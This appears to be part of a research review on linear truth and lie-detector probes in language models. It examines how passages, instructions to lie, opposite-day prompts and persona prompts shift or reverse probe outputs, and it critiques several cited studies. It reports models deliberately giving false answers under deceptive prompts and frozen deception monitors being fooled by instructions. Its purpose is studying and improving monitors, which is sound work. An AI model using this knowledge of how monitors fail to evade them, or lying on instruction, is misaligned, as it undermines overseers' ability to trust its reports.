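#### Irrelevant premises

Schouten and colleagues also trained probes on hypotheses alone and applied them to hypotheses that followed premises, as someone would do with a frozen probe. The premises affected these probes' outputs too. For the science items in Llama-2-7B, the logistic-regression probe scored right answers 0.54 higher than wrong ones after affirmed premises and 0.18 higher after denied ones.

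But the same probes responded to premises that had no bearing on the answer. The researchers replaced each premise with an unrelated sentence or with random letters, as in "The statement 'Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk.' is correct." The table shows how much these replacements changed the probability of a science hypothesis, as a multiple of the real premise's effect.

| Model | Probe's training | Random letters | Unrelated premise |
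|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Hypotheses alone | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-13B | Hypotheses alone | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| Llama-2-7B | With affirmed premises | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-13B | With affirmed premises | 0.54 | 0.48 |

For a probe trained on hypotheses alone, gibberish moved the score at least as much as relevant evidence did, and the problem was worse in the larger model. These figures measure the size of the shift, not its direction. Gibberish may raise some scores and lower others, while real premises raise the scores of supported hypotheses and lower those of contradicted ones, so an average over many items can still show the effect of the content. But for any single statement, a shift after a passage may be unrelated to the passage's content.

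A comparison of prompts with and without a passage therefore needs a third condition with irrelevant text. An experiment on source instructions largely avoids this problem because the passage is the same under both instructions, but it still needs a control for how the instructions are worded.

#### Layers and instruction training

Schouten and colleagues found no layer that represented whether the science items were true in fact before later layers took the prompt into account. At every layer where a probe beat chance, it also responded to the premises. Lampinen and colleagues' results agree, since the shifts in their conversations appeared as soon as factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the network.

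Schouten and colleagues also compared two versions of OLMo-7B, an open model, one trained to follow instructions and one not. In the later layers, the probe on the instruction-trained version responded more strongly to whether the text affirmed or denied a premise. They suggest that instruction training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. This is only one pair of models, but it gives a reason to expect that chat models, which are the ones that can obey source instructions, will also have truth signals that follow the passage more closely.

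#### Moving a premise along the truth direction

A premise and a hypothesis could both have readable truth values without one affecting the other, so Schouten and colleagues tested for a link by intervening on layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B. In affirmed premises, they shifted the activations at the word "correct" and the full stop after it towards false along the truth direction, by the distance between the average true and average false activations. They then measured the hypothesis with the same probe.

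Supported hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable, as expected if the model now treats the premise as less true. The largest change was about ten percentage points. The shift simply carrying over from the premise to later tokens can't explain this result, because that would have moved every hypothesis in the same direction. The researchers measured the probe's output, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model's answers would have changed.

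This suggests one way a source instruction could alter the truth signal. An instruction before the passage could change the model's representation of the truth of the passage's sentences, and that change could carry over to the statement it judges later. An instruction after the passage, as in Minder and colleagues' prompts, could only change how later tokens use the passage.

### Angles between truth vectors

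Adarsh and colleagues looked at the geometry directly. For each statement they wrote four prompts, telling the model either to support the statement or to refute it, with and without a passage. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the model began its reply. For a true statement, the supporting run counts as "true" and the refuting run as "false", and for a false statement it is the other way round. The statement's truth vector at a given layer is

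$$v = a_{\text{true}} - a_{\text{false}}$$

where $a$ is the activation. Writing $v_{\text{c}}$ for the vector with a passage and $v_{\text{nc}}$ for the one without, they computed an angle and a relative magnitude:

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{\text{c}} \cdot v_{\text{nc}}}{\lVert v_{\text{c}} \rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{nc}} \rVert}\right) \qquad m = \frac{\lVert v_{\text{c}} \rVert^2}{\lVert v_{\text{nc}} \rVert^2}$$

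They then averaged each quantity over all the statements in a dataset.

In all four models, the angle between the vectors with and without a passage was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and then fell sharply. It reached its minimum near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models, then either levelled off or rose again. For passages that contradict common knowledge, it rose in every model except the smallest, SmolLM3-3B.

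Adarsh and colleagues found larger angles for contradicting passages than for agreeing ones. They also compared each type of passage with five kinds of irrelevant text, from random letters to Wikipedia paragraphs. The table shows how many degrees larger the final-layer angle was with the real passage, as a range over the five comparisons. A negative number means the irrelevant text turned the vector further.

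| Model | Contradicting passage | Agreeing passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 to 22.4 | −10.3 to 2.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12.5 to 16.7 | 0.1 to 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.8 to 8.5 | −9.1 to −1.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.0 to 4.9 | −3.1 to 1.7 |

Four of the five irrelevant texts matched the real passage in length, so added words alone don't explain the extra turn in Llama and Mistral. Vector lengths show less of a pattern. With contradicting passages, the relative magnitude in the final layer was 1.20 in Llama, 1.26 in SmolLM3 and 0.98 in the other two, so contradiction did not generally shrink the gap between the "true" and "false" runs.

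#### The label cancels

These results look like evidence that a contradicting passage turns the truth direction. But neither formula depends on whether any statement is true. Let $s$ be the activation in the supporting run minus the activation in the refuting run, and let $y$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Then $v = y\,s$, and the same $y$ applies with and without the passage, so

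$$v_{\text{c}} \cdot v_{\text{nc}} = y^2\,(s_{\text{c}} \cdot s_{\text{nc}}) = s_{\text{c}} \cdot s_{\text{nc}}$$

The lengths don't depend on $y$ either. If $s$ is (2, 1) without the passage and (1, 3) with it, the angle is 45° and the relative magnitude is 2, whether the statement is true or false. The averages don't depend on the label because Adarsh and colleagues average the angles and ratios, not the vectors. Swapping every "true" and "false" label in the dataset would therefore leave the curves unchanged.

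What the angle does measure is how a passage changes the difference between being told to support a statement and being told to refute it. Part of that difference may concern truth. To see how little the angle can reveal about that part, suppose that

$$s = r + y\,t$$

where $r$ is the difference that the request makes for every statement and $t$ is the difference that truth makes. Both of the following cases are invented, and both describe a true statement:

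- **Truth reverses, but the angle is small.** The request part is (10, 0) throughout, and the passage flips the truth part from (0, 1) to (0, −1). The vector goes from (10, 1) to (10, −1), which is a turn of only 11°.
- **Truth stays the same, but the angle is large.** The truth part is (0, 0, 1) throughout, and the passage changes the request part from (10, 0, 0) to (0, 10, 0). The vector turns by 89°.

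The same activations would allow a better measurement. With equal numbers of true and false statements, averaging the signed vectors *before* computing the angle cancels $r$ and leaves $t$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k y_k\,s_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \left(y_k\,r + t\right) = t$$

This is the familiar difference of means. Adarsh and colleagues did train probes of this kind, along with others that use the labels, and their accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Truth was therefore readable from these activations, but that doesn't show that the reported angles follow truth. The angles also correlated only weakly with changes in the probabilities that the models gave to the words "True" and "False".

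Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, give independent evidence that the last token of a prompt can mix a judgment with the reply the prompt requires. They varied how the model had to express its verdict, without changing a passage or the source of the answer. The AUROC of a probe fitted under the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" fell from 0.815 to 0.650 when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

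Jang and colleagues then subtracted activations for the same input under different instructions and found a small set of directions, usually about eight, that explained the recurring differences. Removing these directions from the probe brought its AUROC under the negated question back to 0.802. In the notation above, this removed much of $r$ and kept $t$. Applying the same correction to Adarsh and colleagues' activations would help show whether contradicting passages rotate the truth part or only the request part.

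The comparison between contradicting and agreeing passages has two further weaknesses. Adarsh and colleagues kept only the statements on which a model followed all four prompts. With a passage present, Llama followed the instructions on 51% of the contradicting items and 41% of the agreeing ones, so the two averages are computed over partly different statements. They also acknowledge that the dataset was designed for larger models than the ones they tested, which may not have learned some of the facts that the passages contradict.

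### When the passage agrees with the world

Bao and colleagues found that truth probes keep working when the prompt contains a passage. They trained probes on bare factual statements, such as ones about cities and chemical symbols, and applied them unchanged to Llama-3.1-8B in three tasks:

- **SciQ**, multiple-choice science questions with a passage, where each of 1,000 questions appears once with the right option and once with a random wrong one;
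- **BoolQ**, yes-no questions about a passage, where each appears once with the right answer and once with the opposite;
- **XSum**, news articles paired with either an accurate summary or one that annotators had marked as containing invented content.

The probes generally separated right answers from wrong ones in all three, and they usually did better when the prompt included solved examples or listed the possible answers. A frozen truth probe trained on one-line statements can therefore still work on prompts with passages.

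The passages in SciQ and BoolQ are ordinary reference texts, so an answer that agrees with the passage is normally also factually true. As with the passage that correctly names Paris, a high score therefore can't show whether the probe detects agreement with the passage or factual truth.

XSum is a little more informative because a model is unlikely to know the details of a particular news story, so a probe that detects an invented detail has probably used the article. But this shows only that the probe can use a text when the model has no competing knowledge. The accurate and inaccurate summaries also come from different datasets, so differences in style could have helped the probe tell them apart.

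In a separate test without passages, Bao and colleagues placed five solved questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, before the one that the probes had to judge. The probes performed almost equally well whether all five solutions were right or the last three were wrong. But the wrong solutions concerned other questions, so they didn't contradict anything about the one being judged. Slocum and colleagues' system prompts, by contrast, argued for the same claim that the probe then judged.

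Bao and colleagues' test could show whether the probe tracks world truth or passage truth if it used Longpre and colleagues' entity swap. For each SciQ question, the wrong option would replace the right answer in the passage, and the probe would stay the same. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the original passages should stay near 0.9 after the swap if it tracks world truth. If it tracks passage truth, its AUROC should fall to about 0.1, because it would rank the wrong option above the right one as reliably as it used to do the reverse. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest a score closer to 0.1 when the false answer is believable, although they used a much larger model and far more persuasive text.

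## Truth probes when only the instruction changes

Slocum and colleagues found that a believable false text can reverse a truth probe's output. An instruction might do the same without any false text. Several studies have tested this by keeping the statements fixed and changing only what the prompt asks the model to do with them, such as assessing them, lying about them or answering in character. None of these studies puts a contradicting passage in the prompt, so they test instructions that resemble source instructions, some more closely than others.

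### Asking whether a statement is correct

The mildest instruction asks for an honest assessment. Poulis and colleagues trained separate probes on bare statements and on the same statements with a question, then measured the cosine between the two probe directions at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tried several control prompts.

| Prompt | Wording | Direction compared with the bare statement's |
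|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | The city of Paris is in France. | – |
| Question and cue | Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer: | Nearly perpendicular for simple facts |
| Question only | Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. | Closely aligned |
| Nonsense and cue | Green table running bright. The city of Paris is in France. Answer: | Low similarity in most layers, but higher than with the question and cue |
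| Reading request and cue | Read the following sentence. The city of Paris is in France. Answer: | As for nonsense and cue |

With the question and cue, the cosine was low in the early and middle layers for every kind of statement. It was close to zero for simple facts, including negated ones and pairs joined by "and". It rose in the last layers for arithmetic and for statements that involve counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille."

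Probes trained on bare statements also performed worse when Poulis and colleagues applied them, without retraining, to the prompts with the question and cue. AUROC dropped sharply at some layers for single-city statements and their negations, and it was consistently much lower for counting statements. It fell less for arithmetic. The largest arithmetic drop came at layer 12 on one-step sums, where AUROC had started at only about 0.65.

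The losses on single-city statements occurred only in some layers, so the two directions were probably more similar than a cosine near zero suggests. The covariance-weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues use would better measure how far the direction turned.

In one control, removing "Answer:" brought the direction back close to the bare statement's, even though the question was still there. So the question alone did little to the truth direction at the end of the statement, and the large change appeared only at a later token, where the model was about to reply. In another control, replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference, so the punctuation wasn't responsible.

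Probes trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts with bare statements (at layer 25) and 1.0 with questions. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to simple facts with bare statements but reached 0.96 with questions. The nonsense and reading prompts also ended in "Answer:" but produced no such improvement, so the cue alone doesn't explain it. Asking for an assessment apparently brings different kinds of statement closer to a common direction, although in the two Gemma models the gain appeared for counting statements instead of arithmetic.

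That common direction might represent whether the reply will be affirmative, rather than whether the statement is true. Every question calls for an affirmative reply to a true statement, so the labels for world truth and for the prescribed answer are identical. Poulis and colleagues found closely aligned directions for questions that call for "True" or "False" and questions that call for "Yes" or "No". This makes it unlikely that the probes detected one particular output word, but they could still have detected affirmative replies in general.

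This is a reason not to use a prompt with no instruction as the baseline for source instructions. Such a prompt neither asks for an answer nor names a source, so if the truth direction changes when "answer from the passage" is added, the request for an answer alone could be responsible. Comparing "answer from the passage" with "answer from your own knowledge", with the same cue at the end of both, removes that explanation. The close agreement among the differently worded questions also suggests that wording alone would be unlikely to produce a large angle between the truth directions for the two source instructions.

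### Telling the model to lie

An instruction to lie makes the prescribed answer the opposite of world truth, so it can show which of the two a probe tracks. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) ran an early version of this test on LLaMA-2-70B-chat in *Localizing Lying in Llama*. They compared the model's usual system prompt with prompts telling it to lie, using easy true-or-false statements that a smaller model had already classified correctly. The best lying prompts brought accuracy below 5%, which a model can achieve only by working out the correct answer and giving the opposite.

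They trained probes to predict whether a statement was true, using the outputs of individual attention heads at the last token. Up to about layer 23 of 80, many probes trained under either the honest or the lying prompt were still about 90% accurate under the other. In later layers, the accuracy of many probes under the other prompt fell as low as 10%, and the honest and lying directions were nearly opposite.

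Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses this representation around layers 19 to 23. Activation patching also identified these layers. Copying the outputs of their attention heads from an honest run into a lying run raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. Copying the outputs of only 46 selected heads gave 83% on science facts and between 40% and 72% on five other topics.

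The patching shows that these layers matter, but not exactly what they contain. If the honest run judged the same statement, as is usual in such experiments, the copied outputs could have included the correct verdict as well as the instruction to be honest. The reversed probes are also ambiguous because, like the ally-only probes in Jayabahu's game, they may have learned to track the model's verdict, which the lying prompt then flipped, while truth stayed readable along another direction.

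#### Three prompts and many models

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) used three prompts that asked a model to assess a statement by answering only "True" or "False". The neutral prompt called the model an AI assistant. The truthful prompt called it honest and asked it to assess the statement "correctly", while the deceptive prompt called it dishonest and asked it to do so "incorrectly". The table shows how often the models' answers were factually right on simple affirmative statements.

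| Model | Neutral prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.33% | 10.25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.13% | 15.87% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.06% | 49.38% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.02% | 59.84% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.21% | 60.17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.60% | 78.55% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.03% | 92.16% |

Only Llama and Gemma, in the top two rows, readily followed the deceptive instructions, although Long and colleagues conclude that all the models did. Mistral hardly followed them at all. The paper goes on to study the activations of Llama and Gemma, but even these two followed the instructions less reliably on negated statements, where Llama still answered correctly 32% of the time and Gemma 44%.

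They trained a new probe for each prompt and layer, and each probe read the last token before the model's answer. The label was the answer the prompt called for, so a true statement was labelled "False" under the deceptive prompt. In Llama, the accuracy of a type of probe designed to cope with negation was close to chance up to layer 8. It peaked between layers 15 and 17, at 84% under the truthful prompt, 86% under the neutral one and 80% under the deceptive one.

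#### Did the factual signal survive?

Long and colleagues take these accuracies as evidence that the model preserves its factual signal and that deception happens later, when the model selects its output word. They write that a single dividing plane predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. But they fitted a separate plane for each prompt, and separate planes would be just as accurate if the truth direction had reversed between prompts.

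To see why, let $y$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Suppose that under the truthful prompt each activation is $y\,t$, where $t$ is a truth direction of length 1. The deceptive prompt instructs the model to answer $-y$. The table compares three possibilities for the activations under that prompt, where $u$ is a direction perpendicular to $t$.

| What the deceptive prompt does | Activation | Direction the new probe finds | Accuracy | Cosine with the truthful prompt's probe |
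|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves truth alone | $y\,t$ | $-t$ | 100% | −1 |
| Reverses it | $-y\,t$ | $t$ | 100% | 1 |
| Turns it | $y\,u$ | $-u$ | 100% | 0 |

The cosine is −1 when the representation of truth does not change, because the deceptive prompt's labels are reversed. The accuracy is the same in every row. Either the cosines or a test of the truthful prompt's probe, applied unchanged to the deceptive prompt, would distinguish the three cases, but Long and colleagues report neither.

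Their result shows that the deceptive prompt hadn't erased the information about world truth. A probe that predicts the opposite of the truth becomes a truth probe when its sign is changed, so a linear probe could still recover world truth under that prompt with roughly 80% accuracy. The result doesn't show whether an existing monitor with a frozen probe would still have worked. In a different model, Campbell and colleagues found that many frozen probes failed from the middle layers onwards.

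#### The shift around layers 10 to 15

Long and colleagues also looked for changes in the activations as a whole. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. They averaged the features over a dataset under each prompt and compared the averages. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive averages moved sharply apart around layers 10 to 15 and were furthest apart near layer 16. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

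They describe this as a reorientation between truth and lies, but each average covers true and false statements together, so most of what distinguishes the two cancels out. Suppose that true and false statements have activations of (5, 1) and (5, −1) under the truthful prompt, and (−5, 1) and (−5, −1) under the deceptive one. The average moves from (5, 0) to (−5, 0), but the second coordinate, which separates true from false, hasn't changed. The averages would be the same if its signs had reversed under the deceptive prompt.

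The shift therefore shows the depth at which the deceptive prompt starts to have an effect. That depth is close to layers 12 to 16, where Minder and colleagues found that a source instruction takes effect in a fine-tuned version of the same model. One would also expect the shift if the model simply represented "I have been told to lie" at that depth.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) supports that interpretation with trials in which a model was told to lie and failed. The failed lies grouped with the successful lies along a direction separating prompts to be honest from prompts to lie, so that direction reflected the instruction rather than what the model did. The failed lies matched neither the successful lies nor the honest answers along a true–false direction.

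### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues applied a frozen probe under a changed instruction. They trained the probe on general science questions with no other text in the prompt, then added a short exchange in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. In the scripted reply, the assistant plays along by denying that it is opposite day. Two examples follow, one of which gives the answer that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

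In Gemma 3 27B, the probe's margin between correct and incorrect answers fell substantially after the announcement and became negative after the examples. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A probe for ethics also reversed, as did the truth probe in Qwen3 14B, though less clearly.

An instruction with two examples can reverse a truth probe's output even when the prompt makes no false claim about the question being judged. The obvious explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give, since ordinary training data doesn't distinguish that from truth. Ying and colleagues built a dataset that separates what is true from what the user expects, and probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statements did poorly on it.

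Refitting the probe with opposite-day prompts was meant to remove this problem. But after the conversation about chakras described earlier, the refitted probe still reversed on chakra questions, though not on general facts. The accuracy of the model's answers followed a similar pattern, falling from 77.8% to 0% on chakras but only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general facts. The original probe, trained without opposite-day prompts, behaved much the same way in this conversation.

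Contrast-consistent search, the unsupervised method, did worse. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that were at least 90% accurate on general questions in an empty prompt. After a long conversation, many of these probes ranked even general facts worse than chance.

#### Role, text and label

In another conversation, two copies of a language model argued about whether they are conscious. The probe's scores for questions on that subject swung back and forth depending on which side the model was taking. The earlier arguments remained in the prompt throughout, so having read a claim can't explain the swings. Lampinen and colleagues think the activations change to fit the role the model is playing.

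They also tested whether a later message could undo such a change. At the end of the chakra conversation, they added a request to review it for problems and a reply criticising the earlier claims. This moved the scores on chakra questions a long way back towards the correct answers, although the margin stayed below zero. The added reply explicitly criticises the false claims, so the change could come from its content and not from the request. The result therefore may not predict what an instruction such as "ignore the passage" would do.

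The shifts were much smaller after science fiction stories than after conversations, which suggests that labelling a text as fiction limits its effect on the probe. If so, an instruction that tells a model how to treat a passage might also limit the passage's effect. However, the stories and the conversations were different texts, so something other than the label may explain the difference. A cleaner test would present the same passage once as a story and once as fact.

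The effect of an intervention can also change with the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing the model's internal representations in one direction made it more likely to answer "Yes" to questions in an empty prompt. The same push made it answer "No" more often after the chakra conversation, but kept its original effect after the conversation about consciousness.

### Answering in character

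A persona prompt tells a model whose views to express, which is closer to a source instruction than a command to lie is. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts for 15 historical characters. For each character, it compared false statements the character would have believed, such as the view of Darwin's contemporaries that an invisible aether carries light, with false statements the character would have rejected.

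The model identified itself as the character every time. For all 15 characters, a frozen truth probe scored the believed falsehoods higher, relative to the rejected ones, than it had without the prompt. But the believed falsehoods still scored close to the other falsehoods and outside the range for true statements.

Slocum and colleagues used system prompts that argued for a particular claim instead of describing a character, and these had a far stronger effect on the same model. The two studies also used different probes, layers and claims, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the difference holds up, an instruction about whose answer to give would disturb a truth signal less than a passage that argues for a falsehood.

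The persona study also shows that a frozen probe can fail for reasons unrelated to the instruction. Its probe, trained on plain text, still worked in a chat format at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but was no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. A researcher who tested only layers 24 to 30 might have blamed the persona for a failure caused by the chat format.

#### The same replies under different prompts

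von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on personas that reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. They asked three models yes-or-no questions, first as an ordinary assistant and then in character, and kept 8,916 replies after checking that the assistant was right and the character wrong.

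When each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, most of the probes did fairly well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But a probe could score this well by detecting the persona prompt rather than whether the reply was true. So von Klinski and colleagues also placed both replies after the same prompt, using the persona prompt in one version and the ordinary assistant prompt in another. The replies and the probe are the same in both versions, so comparing the versions isolates the effect of the instruction.

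The table gives the AUROCs of five existing probes and a new one for ranking factually correct replies above false ones.

| What the probe was trained on | Both replies after assistant prompt | Both replies after persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.766 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.976 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.819 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
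| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.991 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.986 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: chat-format statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.978 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe separates the replies almost perfectly after the assistant prompt but ranks them mostly backwards after the persona prompt. So an instruction can reverse a probe's ranking of identical sentences. But the scores of two other existing probes fell by no more than about 0.09, so the reversal is a property of particular probes and doesn't show that the persona removed information about truth from the activations.

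The compliance test, in the last column, helps explain the failures. In one example, the instruction is to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct reply, (13), breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong reply, [11], follows it. A truth probe should still score (13) higher, but all five existing probes in the table strongly favored the wrong reply that followed the rule.

von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by adding examples in which obedience and truth conflict. For instance, the system prompt demands the answer "No" to whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both "Yes" and "No" as replies, and labels each by whether it is factually correct. The resulting probe was almost unaffected by the persona prompt. A version restricted to the topics that the older probes had used did equally well, so the benefit didn't come from covering more subjects.

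Reading the plain-text probe at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the last token of the statement, raised its AUROC after the persona prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Its score on the compliance test rose only from 0.070 to 0.164, which suggests that a better token can make a probe more accurate without correcting what it tracks.

The new probe was weakest on characters from fictional worlds. For a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books, its AUROC after the persona prompt was 0.892 in Llama and 0.693 in Gemma 3 27B. Those worlds have their own facts, which are well documented in models' training text. A passage that contradicts world knowledge similarly presents its own facts, on a smaller scale, which is a reason to test the new probe on such passages before relying on it for them.

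The probes probably have sources of error beyond the three properties tested. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on the compliance test and two similar tests, yet its AUROC after the persona prompt was 0.171.

### When the instruction is the label

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) placed the same factual sentence after a prompt to be honest and after a prompt to be deceptive, then trained deception probes to tell which prompt came before it. They left out the last five tokens of the sentence so that the probes couldn't rely on its ending.

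They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of prompts, the facts, the tokens and the layer, and measured how well the probes detected deception in other settings. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

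This doesn't show that prompts account for 70% of what a truth probe detects. The sentence is the same in both halves of every training pair, so its truth can't help predict the label. A probe can learn only the difference between the two prompts, so changing the prompts changes the task. The percentages also depend on how much each factor varied. The prompts covered many kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, but the probes used only layers 20, 25 and 31.

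Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive. A simpler possibility is that they detect an instruction to deceive, whether or not the model obeys it. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often "the instruction was deceptive" coincides with "the model lied", when both instructions are equally common:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

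Here $d$ is the rate of lying under each instruction. If every wrong answer counts as a lie, Long and colleagues' results on simple statements give Llama-3.1-8B lying rates of 2.9% under the truthful prompt and 89.8% under the deceptive one, so the two labels agree 93% of the time. A probe that detected only the instruction would look like a good lie detector. For Mistral-7B, the rates are 3.9% and 7.8%, so the labels agree only 52% of the time and the same probe would be almost useless.

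Jayabahu also ran a control in which the inserted replies gave no answer, so the replies could not be lies. Probes could still distinguish the honest instructions from the deceptive ones.

Likewise, a probe trained to distinguish "passage only" from "own knowledge" might work perfectly, and might find something close to Minder and colleagues' source-selection direction, but it would provide no evidence about how the model represents Paris and London.

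### From lying to following a passage

These experiments are most useful here as warnings about probes. Instructions reversed the outputs of frozen probes in several models, often because the probe had learned to track obedience or the expected answer. This problem isn't specific to lying, so a probe trained only where the model should answer from its own knowledge could easily reverse under "passage only". Probes trained on examples where truth and the prescribed answer conflict were much more reliable under different instructions, though they still failed in some conversations.

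Findings about the truth signal in models told to lie are harder to apply here, because answering from a passage isn't lying. A model has to work out the true verdict before it can reliably give a false one, which helps explain why probes can still find world truth when a model lies. But a model asked to answer "What is the capital of France?" from a passage that says it is London can copy "London" without ever retrieving "Paris". World truth might therefore be less readable under "passage only" than under an instruction to lie.

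The two instructions also call for different verdicts. With the passage "The capital of France is London" in the prompt, a model judging the usual three statements should respond as follows:

| The capital of France is… | "Answer from your own knowledge" | "Answer from the passage" | "Give the wrong answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | true | false | false |
| London | false | true | true |
| Rome | false | false | true |

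Following the passage and lying produce the same verdicts on Paris and London. They differ only on Rome, because lying reverses every verdict and the passage changes just two. An experiment on source instructions could include the third instruction as a control. If a frozen probe's score rose for London and fell for Paris under "passage only" but stayed low for Rome, the probe would be tracking the passage or the answer the passage calls for. If the score for Rome rose as well, the instruction would be causing the kind of general reversal that Lampinen and colleagues saw in their opposite-day experiment.

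## Passages presented as someone's opinion

Presenting a passage as someone's opinion can get a model to give the passage's answer without asking it for anything false. If Bob believes that the capital of France is London, then "London" is the correct answer to "What is the capital of France in Bob's opinion?" An instruction to lie, or to follow a false passage, asks for a factually wrong answer.

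"The capital of France is London" is false. "Bob thinks the capital of France is London" can be true in the same world, where the capital is Paris and Bob is mistaken. Opinion framing therefore changes the proposition that the model judges and need not change its standard of truth. With "answer from the passage", the question is still about France, but the passage becomes the standard. (The usual prompt gives only Bob's words, and people don't always believe what they say.)

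### What a probe should read

Suppose the prompt has established Bob's view, and the model then reads "Bob thinks the capital of France is…", completed with one of three cities. Each sentence contains a shorter claim about France, which can differ from the whole sentence in truth:

| City | The capital of France is… | Bob thinks the capital of France is… |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | true | false |
| London | false | true |
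| Rome | false | false |

These columns match world truth and passage truth in the earlier example, so a probe that ranks London first among the sentences about Bob may be measuring world truth correctly.

A researcher could read the activations at the city's name, which completes the claim about France, or at the full stop, which completes the whole sentence. The expected ranking depends on what the model represents:

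| What the model represents | At the city's name | At the full stop |
|---|---|---|
| World truth of each claim as it ends | Paris on top | London on top |
| Bob's view | London on top | London on top |
| Both, along separate directions | Paris on top along one, London along the other | The same |

At the full stop, a model that still represents what is true in the world is indistinguishable from one that tracks Bob's view. The representation at the city's name is more informative but not decisive, because the model might already treat the sentence about Bob as complete there.

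A better test adds a plain statement after Bob's, such as "The capital of France is Paris." This statement is also about France, so Paris ranks highest by world truth and London by Bob's view. If the model stores both world truth and Bob's view, separate probes could recover them, and a frozen probe might track either one, depending on its training data.

The attribution also has to come before the claim. In "The capital of France is London, Bob thinks", causal attention makes the activations at "London" the same as they would be without "Bob thinks".

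### Label-free probes and Alice's opinion

An early warning about opinions in prompts came from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They began by proving that the loss in contrast-consistent search, the label-free method described earlier, fits any yes-or-no property as well as it fits truth. Let $h$ be such a property of a question, coded as 1 or 0. A probe that outputs $h$ for the "Yes" text and $1-h$ for the "No" text has a loss of

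$$\big[h - (1 - (1-h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0$$

The first term cancels, and the second is 0 because either $h$ or $1-h$ is 0. But the proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it.

Farquhar and colleagues worked mainly with DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B and a set of film reviews. They made a pair of texts from each review, one calling it positive and the other calling it negative, and trained 50 probes from different random starting points. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each pair, the probes' accuracy on the review's sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the contrast-consistent-search probes instead identified the added word every time.

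In the next experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on reviews and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." It gave Alice's verdict, which the researchers had chosen at random, and ended with "What do you think? I think it is", followed by "positive" or "negative". The label-free probes accurately recovered Alice's verdict but failed to recover the review's sentiment. One mention of the verdict was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while an instruction-trained version of T5 needed about five.

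In a third experiment, Alice's opinion was not stated. In a few solved examples, Alice sorted texts by topic but deliberately gave wrong answers for companies because of a dislike of capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent-search probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, but they were still accurate on other topics. Two simpler label-free methods were accurate on companies too.

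#### What the probes may have found

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the review experiment may not have represented Alice's view. A probe for her view should output 1 when the text's final word, "positive" or "negative", agrees with her verdict, and 0 otherwise. A probe that only checks whether the final word matches the word Alice used gives the same outputs.

In both experiments, a probe that followed Alice's opinion could also have been tracking the truth of the whole sentence. "I think it is positive" is a claim about what the narrator thinks, and the narrator supposedly copies Alice. The topic texts ended with a sentence of the form *Alice says "Choice 2"*, which is true if Alice says that. The results are strong evidence that researchers using label-free methods can't tell whose view of the truth they have found, but weak evidence that an opinion displaces the model's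 own assessment.

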